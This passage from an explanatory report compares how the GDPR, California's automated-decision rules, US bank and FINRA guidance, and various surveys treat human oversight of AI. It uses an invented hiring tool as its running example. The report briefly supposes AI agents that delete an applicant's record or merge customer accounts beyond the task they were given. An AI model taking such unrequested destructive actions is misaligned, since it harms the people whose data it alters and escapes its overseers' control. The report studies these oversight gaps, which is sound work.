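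The outcome is less clear if the recruiters glance at some of the lower-ranked applications. The Court set no percentage above which a person draws "strongly" on a score. Even a 99% acceptance rate would not settle the matter, because reviewers could reach it either by accepting scores blindly or by checking them carefully. SCHUFA also calculated scores for its own business, whereas a software provider may only process applications on an employer's instructions. In that case, the employer would probably be answerable for the ranking.

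Article 22 makes exceptions for fully automated decisions that are necessary for entering into a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The 2018 guidelines discuss a company that may need software to produce a shortlist because it receives tens of thousands of applications for a job. The employer here could argue the same about its 10,000 applications a month, but necessity would be harder to establish because six full-time recruiters could read them all.

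Even if the argument succeeds, rejected applicants can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. This helps only those who ask. If they asked as rarely as UnitedHealth's patients allegedly appealed, about 0.2% of the time, a person would look at 19 of the 9,500 rejections.

User monitoring alone cannot take the employer outside Article 22, because the employer could read every prompt its recruiters type without any person taking part in ranking the applicants.

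### California's definition of a reviewer

California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, wrote the qualities of a reviewer into the rule itself. Its regulations cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. As Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the text, technology substantially replaces people when a business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". For human involvement, the reviewer has to:

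- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

The second condition rules out a recruiter who sees only a score or who has the application on screen but doesn't read it. The third rules out a junior employee who has to follow the ranking. According to the National Law Review, the work will therefore probably fall to relatively senior people. That could be a problem for the employer, because reading every application takes 833 hours a month and senior managers rarely have that much time.

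The CPPA proposed the regulations in November 2024 and narrowed them the following May. *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* (Wagner, 2025) reports that the agency's board approved them unanimously on 24 July 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, such as hiring and lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part that covers it.

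An employer that falls under those rules must tell applicants about the technology before using it, explain on request how it used the technology in their case, and generally let them opt out. An employer whose reviewers meet all three conditions has none of these duties, because its tool falls outside the definition. This gives companies a reason to improve their review, but also a reason to exaggerate how good it is.

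The campaign group Consumer Watchdog objected to how far the CPPA had narrowed the definition. Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially "facilitates" a human decision, meaning that a person used its output as a key factor. Consumer Watchdog warned that, without that word, the right to opt out seemed to apply only where technology fully replaces a person's judgement. The final text is slightly broader than that, because it also covers technology used with a person who fails one of the three conditions. But it no longer covers a recruiter who reads every application and still relies heavily on the ranking.

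Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes the exemption for human involvement as bringing California closer to the GDPR. That is true of the GDPR's wording, but the SCHUFA judgment is closer to California's abandoned draft. The judgment's test of whether others draw strongly on a score is similar to the draft's test of whether the score is a key factor in their decision.

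None of the three conditions depends on how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose the employer's reviewers are well trained, read every application and have full authority, but catch only 40% of the tool's errors. They would meet California's definition and still leave 120 of the 200 wrong rankings uncorrected. A catch rate this low is quite possible, given how often reviewers in experiments accepted wrong advice.

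Under one exception, which concerns the tool itself, an employer can refuse opt-outs if it uses the technology only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that has never checked a sample of its rankings would struggle to show that the technology works or that it does not discriminate.

User monitoring alone would also fail here. A course for recruiters may help meet the first condition, and records of which applications they opened may help meet the second, but only if recruiters review the rankings at all.

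### US banks and the test of the model

American bank regulators have focused on the model for much longer. Guidance from 2011 called for banks to have their models validated, generally by people who had neither built nor used them. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators jointly replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, checking whether it performs as expected and where its limits lie. The bank then compares the model's outputs with real outcomes and keeps monitoring it as customers, products or markets change. If performance falls outside the bank's thresholds, it may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The same principles apply to a model bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

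The regulators also describe "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. These requirements are close to what Sterz and colleagues ask of any overseer, but the expert's job is to question the model, not to approve individual decisions. The 2026 text is looser on independence than its predecessor, since the quality of validation now depends on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure".

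Suppose the invented employer is a large bank. To follow the guidance, it would test the ranking tool on old applications before using it, have an independent expert check a sample of rankings each month, and give that expert enough influence to get the tool changed or withdrawn. The bank could compare rankings with outcomes only for the applicants it hired, just as a lender can check only the loans it made.

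User monitoring has a small role because, as the regulators point out, even an accurate model is risky if people misuse it. The bank might check whether managers are choosing executives with a tool meant for ranking cashiers. But records of what staff do could not show whether the tool ranks cashiers correctly.

The guidance may require little of the bank in practice. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they want effort to match a model's importance to the business. They define model risk by its financial consequences, and a wrong ranking can deny an applicant a job without causing the bank any financial loss. A bank could therefore class a hiring tool as minor and do little beyond listing it and monitoring its performance.

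The guidance is also not enforceable. Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices caused by poorly managed models. A bank that did nothing but log its employees' prompts would depart from the guidance without breaching any duty in it.

### Generative AI and agents at banks

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Whether it covers the hiring tool therefore depends on how the provider built it. A tool that scores applications with a statistical model is probably in scope, while a tool that uses a large language model to read the CVs is not, even if both make the same 200 errors. Tools that apply fixed rules with no statistical basis are also out of scope.

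The regulators add in a footnote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for systems the guidance does not cover.

In a bulletin published with the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. It also announced that the regulators planned to ask the public for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

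In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework called *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The name comes from a recent executive order and refers to what most people call AI. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

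The OCC's supervisory framework for banks covers both people and systems. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's human on the loop as someone who actively monitors the system and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". A bank may also track average performance and rare failures that could cause serious harm.

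For the recruiter's agent that deleted an applicant's record, a bank following these suggestions would write down which data the agent may read, which actions it may take and when a person must step in, and would consider whether each action can be reversed. A log of the recruiter's prompts would cover almost none of this. However, Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework sets no expectations for banks, so examiners can raise these points but cannot enforce them as rules.

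The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and says a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Readers cannot tell from that statement how thorough the review was, and an examiner has the same problem when a bank makes a similar statement about its loans.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group recently published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

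### Securities firms and rules written for people

User monitoring comes closest to being enough at US securities firms. Rule 3110 of FINRA, the industry body that regulates brokerages, requires each firm to have a system to "supervise the activities of each associated person" (roughly, anyone who works for the firm) that is reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. The firm must assign each registered employee to a supervisor, and brokers must attend a compliance meeting at least once a year, though such a meeting would do little to make an AI agent comply.

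FINRA has not rewritten the rule for AI, but it added a section on generative AI, *GenAI*, to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In it, FINRA says that its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. It suggests monitoring "prompts, responses and outputs", recording which model version the firm used, and having people regularly check outputs for errors or bias.

FINRA says the monitoring is meant to confirm that the AI performs as expected and that the result is compliant. A firm that stored all the prompts could claim to have followed part of FINRA's advice, but it couldn't confirm either of these things from the prompts alone.

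Agents fit the rule less well. Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that they lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. A supervisor can expect a broker to know that some requests are suspicious, and can ask the broker why they moved a customer's money. An agent may lack that knowledge, and its many steps can be hard to trace.

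FINRA's latest advice is more specific. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes the 2027 edition of the report, which FINRA published on 7 December. FINRA suggests giving agents narrow access to systems, keeping detailed logs of their activity and making clear who can shut them down. It also suggests keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether. This is cautious, because the agents Ruppert lists as ones firms are beginning to explore include some that execute trades. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

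Even if the invented employer were a brokerage, securities law would mostly not cover its 200 wrong rankings of job applicants. A closer parallel would be a broker who asks an AI agent to tidy up customer records. The agent merges the accounts of two customers with the same name, and one of them receives the other's statements. A supervisor who reads only prompts would find nothing wrong, because the broker's request was harmless. If the firm had followed FINRA's advice, the agent could not have changed the accounts, and a log would show that it had tried.

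The firm would struggle to defend its supervisory system as "reasonably designed" under Rule 3110 if the system cannot detect what the broker's agent does to customers' accounts, even though the firm had, in a narrow sense, supervised the broker. Ruppert's post creates no new requirements, and FINRA presents its safeguards as suggestions, so the argument would depend on the general wording of the rule.

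Firms also use AI for supervision. Ruppert describes agents that look for insider trading and market manipulation, a form of user monitoring done by software. FINRA advises firms that rely on generative AI for supervision to consider the model's accuracy and reliability. A surveillance agent that misses half the suspicious trades gives a firm a poor view of its employees' conduct, even if the firm's records look complete.

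### One hiring tool under three sets of rules

The table compares four versions of the invented employer, all with a tool that gets 200 of 10,000 rankings wrong. For the last column, we assume that the employer is a large bank and that the tool contains no generative AI.

| What the employer does | GDPR Article 22 | California's rules on automated decisions | US bank model guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
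| Logs recruiters' prompts and lets the tool reject applicants | Applies, so the employer needs an exception and must offer human review | Apply, so the employer owes applicants notice and other rights | Falls short, because nobody tests the tool |
| Has recruiters approve rankings without opening applications | Applies, on the regulators' reading | Apply, because nobody analyses the output | Falls short |
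| Has trained recruiters read every application and override the tool, but they catch only 40% of errors | Probably does not apply | Do not apply | Falls short, unless someone also tests the tool |
| Has no reviewers, but an independent expert tests the tool, checks 500 rankings a month and can have it changed | Applies | Apply, though the tests may help the employer refuse opt-outs | Largely follows it |

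The third employer satisfies the privacy rules but leaves 120 wrong rankings in place every month, and nobody looks for their cause. The fourth corrects only about ten rankings directly, but if it discovers that the tool misreads foreign degrees, it could prevent most of the errors in later months. Its applicants might well be better off in the long run, although the privacy rules treat it much like the employer that only logs prompts.

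To satisfy all three, an employer needs people who properly review individual rankings and someone who tests the tool. The AI Act will require something similar of deployers, and platforms covered by the Platform Work Directive have comparable duties in countries that have already implemented it.

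## What organisations have in place

No survey or audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure directly whether organisations monitor the people who use AI but leave the AI's decisions unchecked. Measuring this would require asking each organisation how it controls the users of a particular AI system, who checks that system's decisions and how many errors those checks find. Most surveys cover only one of these, so anyone looking for the gap has to combine several.

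### Surveys by governments and regulators

PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026) comes closest to covering all three. The PCPD, Hong Kong's privacy regulator, checked organisations ranging from banks to government departments, and 24 of the 60 used AI with personal data. All 24 restricted who could access the data, 20 gave staff AI training, and 17 had rules on how staff may use generative AI. Nineteen kept a "human in the loop", and 15 held regular audits or independent assessments.

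The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology paid for two relevant surveys. For *AI Adoption Research* (2026), interviewers phoned 3,500 businesses in early 2025 and asked those using AI how far people oversee its outputs or decisions. Of those using AI, 84% reported at least some human input or checking, and 2% reported none. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covered 4,450 businesses and found that 17% of those using AI had no policy on it.

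American hospitals provide the best figures on monitoring AI systems after launch. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyse a government-funded survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. About half of the hospitals contacted responded. They reported what share of their predictive models they had evaluated on their own data, including after launch. Eighteen percent did not know whether they evaluated models after launch, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT.

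| Who answered | Controls on users | Review of decisions | Monitoring of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Hong Kong organisations using AI with personal data (PCPD) | 83% train staff; 71% have rules on generative AI | 79% have a "human in the loop" | 63% hold regular audits |
| UK businesses using AI (DSIT) | No figure | 84% report some checking, 67% significant checking | No figure |
| UK businesses using AI (*UK Business Data Survey 2026*) | 17% have no AI policy | No figure | No figure |
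| US hospitals using predictive AI (Chang and colleagues) | No figure | No figure | 79% monitor at least some models, 58% all or most |

The Hong Kong figures look a little like the suspected pattern, because more organisations train their staff than hold audits. But the figures cover only 24 organisations, and the PCPD published only totals. If 20 train their staff and 15 hold audits, between five and nine train staff without holding audits. The PCPD checked each organisation individually, so it could probably work out the exact number.

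In the British figures, about as many businesses that use AI report checking its output as report having a policy on it, so the pattern does not appear there.

Security companies publish more alarming numbers, but about a different problem. Adebayo (2026), in *Shadow AI is already inside your company*, reports that 80% of the AI tools observed by the company Reco operated without "IT oversight". Reco sells software that finds such tools, so it benefits from a high figure. "Oversight" here seems to mean that the IT department knows about a tool and controls its use, so a company could bring every tool under IT oversight without anyone checking an output.

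### What the answers can mean

The invented employer could give good answers in all the surveys of businesses. It trains its recruiters and has rules on chatbots. The recruiters decide whom to interview, so the employer could report a human in the loop, or even significant human input. If it reviews its prompt logs once a year, it could report regular audits. The ranking tool would still make 200 errors a month that nobody looks for.

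The audit figure is especially ambiguous because the PCPD describes regular audits as a way to ensure that the use of AI complies with an organisation's strategies or policies, which an auditor might check by reading staff prompts. In the PCPD's press statement, the Privacy Commissioner also praised organisations for using the human-in-the-loop approach "in monitoring AI systems", which applies one term to both reviewing decisions and monitoring the system. Of the 24 organisations, 23 tested their AI before using it but only 15 hold regular audits, which is a clearer sign of a gap. Some may treat checking the system as a task to finish before launch.

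DSIT's 84% is also hard to apply to hiring. Most of the businesses used AI to process or generate text, where checking can mean reading a draft email before sending it. The person checking can usually recognise a bad email, but the figure does not measure how carefully companies check a tool that ranks people. The interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, who may not know how closely colleagues read the AI's output.

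The hospital survey has the most precise question, because a count of staff log-ins would not qualify as an evaluation of a model. But it doesn't show how many errors the hospitals found or whether they fixed them.

The NAIC, which represents US insurance regulators, found in 2025 that nearly 92% of the health insurers it surveyed had governance principles for AI. Questions this vague can produce very high scores, and an insurer with excellent principles can still approve denials in batches.

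A survey by the insurance broker Gallagher seems closer to the suspected pattern. Insurance Business' *UK businesses bullish on AI* reports that many UK organisations are progressing faster on technical security than on formal AI governance. But formal governance can consist largely of policies for staff, and Gallagher has a commercial interest in companies worrying about uninsured risks.

### High-impact AI in the US government

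US federal agencies must answer questions about individual AI systems, which makes their answers more useful than a company's description of its general practice. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires answers for every fully deployed "high-impact" system, roughly one that is the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people. The agency must state whether it trains operators to interpret the output, whether it has a process for monitoring harmful effects, and whether the system has "an appropriate fail-safe".

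*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register built from OMB's data, lists 445 high-impact systems. Agencies reported having training in place for 45 of them, monitoring for 40 and a fail-safe for 37. They were still working on each safeguard for another 80 to 90 systems, and gave no answer for about 318. The register calls the fail-safe a "human failsafe", but OMB's question does not mention a human, so an automatic shutdown might also count.

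The blank answers overstate the problem because many of the systems were not yet in use. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found in April that over 85% of deployed high-impact systems also lacked some of the required information.

The public record shows training in place for 45 systems and monitoring for 40, so agencies do not appear to be concentrating on people and neglecting the systems. Training is also more than a control on users, because teaching operators to interpret an output helps them review decisions. For most of these systems, the public record shows neither safeguard in place.

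The US Department of Agriculture had gaps in how it governed both people's use of AI and the AI itself. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), its inspector general found in May that the department had missed deadlines for guidance on generative AI and for minimum safeguards on critical AI systems.

Agencies can also claim more than their records support. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about an April 2026 deadline for the safeguards, and several did not respond. NASA told the news site that its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed monitoring as still in progress and an independent review as incomplete. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 deployed systems and moved four others out of deployment, which is a reasonable response if a system's safeguards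 aren't ready.

### The evidence that deployers cannot produce

Consultants who help companies prepare for the AI Act see records that surveys miss. Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, draws on assessments of about a dozen organisations and finds five common gaps:

- a complete list of the AI systems in use
- a written reason for treating each system as high-risk or not
- documents showing who oversees the system and what they may do
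- proof that monitoring and log retention cover the system
- a plan for when the system produces risky or unexplained outputs

When people are asked to name their organisation's AI systems, they typically list the obvious three or four. Then someone from human resources mentions a screening tool in a pilot. When they are asked about oversight, they point to an organisational chart. Sharma wants to see a named reviewer, the decisions that person can make, the triggers for intervention, and a record of what happened when the AI behaved abnormally.

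In several of these cases, the organisation assumes that a general control covers the AI. A company may have a data retention policy but no proof that it applies to the ranking tool's logs, or a plan for cyberattacks but no instructions for recruiters on when to suspend the tool. This is similar to mistaking user monitoring for oversight of the AI, except that here the organisation is often relying on an ordinary office document.

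Sharma runs a consultancy, and the dozen organisations that sought an assessment may be less prepared than average. The article, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also doesn't give the number of organisations with each gap. These limits make it better evidence of the kinds of gaps companies have than of how common they are.

### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies and commentators use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safer than they are, just as greenwashing makes products sound greener. The phrase suits a remotely controlled robot, which sends sensor information to a person and receives instructions back. But people also say they are "in the loop" when they only receive information. A recruiter who gets a daily list of rejected applicants is in the loop in this everyday sense, but may be unable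 to stop a rejection.

Wilson and colleagues also doubt that adding a person improves decisions. They cite an analysis of over 100 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A combination can fall short of that and still beat the person working alone. The clinicians in the knee study, however, did better with the AI's advice than either they or the AI did alone.

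Wilson and colleagues advise asking what effect the person overseeing the AI has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If the person has no evident effect, they consider humanwashing likely. A watchful overseer with nothing to correct could fail this test, so it would be fairer to check whether the overseer catches planted errors. Wilson and colleagues also propose surveys of how often people override AI, which would have the same weakness as any override rate.

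The paper is an argument about language and does not examine any company, so it can't show how common humanwashing is. But organisations do argue that stricter rules should not apply when a human is involved. NAIC (2026) records that the ACLI, a life insurers' trade group, wanted a regulatory review tool to exclude algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions. The regulators refused because such algorithms still influence the people who decide.

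The US government, by contrast, has narrowed its stricter rules for AI. They used to cover AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome, but now apply only if the AI is the principal basis for it. Brookings found 32 systems that lost their high-risk status between 2024 and 2025, including nine for law enforcement at the Department of Justice. In over half the cases, the agency justified the change by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of these justifications may be sound, since an AI that sorts tips for an investigator has less power than one that decides whom to arrest. But if the investigator reads only the top few tips, the AI determines which tips go unread.

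### Why user controls often come first

There is a good case for starting with user controls, because an organisation can't oversee a system it doesn't know it has. Sharma therefore recommends listing systems before doing anything else. At the Department of Agriculture, 73 of 82 known AI uses had no authorisation to operate, according to ExecutiveGov. The department's list came from staff reporting their own tools, and auditors could not confirm that it was complete. MeriTalk quotes the inspector general's warning that relying on self-reporting can create "a false sense of security" and contribute to shadow AI and data leaks.

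Leaks are also urgent, because an employee can expose thousands of applicants' details in one afternoon and nobody can take them back. Adebayo cites an estimate from IBM, which sells security software, that shadow AI added $670,000 to the cost of a data breach.

None of this excuses the employer for leaving its rankings unchecked, because it bought the ranking tool and so knew about it from the start. It can search for unknown chatbots and check known systems at the same time. The argument works better for AI that arrives unnoticed, such as a new feature that a manager switches on in software the company already pays for.

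Companies also have a financial reason to favour user controls. They can buy these ready-made, and a single product can cover dozens of AI tools, whereas each tool that makes decisions needs its own check. In Hong Kong, about half of the organisations using AI had at least three AI systems. If each system needed the 42 hours of reading a month that the employer's ranking tool needs, three would take 126 hours. The organisation would also need different experts, because a recruiter who can spot a misread degree probably can't judge an insurance claim.

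Those experts can be hard to find. Brookings counted over 56,000 technical job listings from the US government since 2016, and fewer than 3% mentioned AI skills. Among hospitals that belonged to a larger group, 62% monitored all or most of their models after launch, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. The two kinds of hospital may differ in other ways too, but a small hospital has fewer people who could do this monitoring.

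User monitoring is also attractive because violations are easy to count. Software can check prompts for passport numbers and chart the total for the board. Wrong rankings are harder to count because recruiters may disagree about which ones are wrong. Finding 200 wrong rankings would also embarrass the managers who bought the tool, whereas a flagged prompt is the recruiter's mistake.

Regulators can change this by asking for results as well as policies. American insurance regulators look at who can challenge an AI system's output and who can intervene when its performance worsens, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. An insurer should also be able to produce test results, monitoring records and proof that its controls work in practice.

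### What an auditor could ask the employer

An auditor could distinguish monitoring users from overseeing the AI by asking for evidence about particular decisions. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Phiri (2026) suggests checking whether an organisation can still show, six months later, what a reviewer saw, which version of the AI produced the recommendation and whether the reviewer could have intervened. Phiri promotes a framework for keeping such records, but the checks are useful without it. In reply, Royce Priem pointed out that nobody can reconstruct some of these facts afterwards, so software has to record them when the reviewer decides.

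For the invented employer, including the recruiter's agent that deleted an applicant's record, the requests could look like this:

| The auditor asks for | An employer that only monitors users can show | An employer that also oversees its AI can show |
|---|---|---|
| A list of AI systems | Chatbots and other apps that staff open | The ranking tool and the agent too, with the decisions each affects |
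| The overseer of the ranking tool | An organisational chart and course certificates | A named person with time for the job and written authority to suspend the tool |
| The file on applicant 4,117 | At most, the name of the recruiter who clicked "approve" | The application, the ranking, the tool's version, what the reviewer saw and when the rejection went out |
| Last month's errors | 50 flagged prompts | The number of rankings someone reread, the errors among them and the groups affected |
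| Proof that reviewers catch errors | A count of approvals | Results from planted errors |
| The last fault it acted on | A warning to a recruiter | Applicants moved up the list, and a report to the provider |
| The agent's record of the interview task | The recruiter's one-sentence request | All 200 actions under the agent's own account, including the deletion |

The employer could prepare most of these documents just for the audit, so the auditor should trace some cases through to their outcomes. For example, the auditor could pick ten overrides and check whether those applicants moved in the list the hiring manager used. The auditor could also test the stop procedure by asking the overseer to suspend the tool during the visit and seeing whether the rankings stop.

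If a recruiter's checks find no errors for months, the auditor should reread some of the applications, because the recruiter may not have done so. If the tool gets 2% of rankings wrong and the recruiter carefully rereads 500 applications a month, the chance of finding no errors in a month is about 1 in 24,000. Even if the tool got only 0.1% wrong, the chance of six months in a row without an error would be about 5%.
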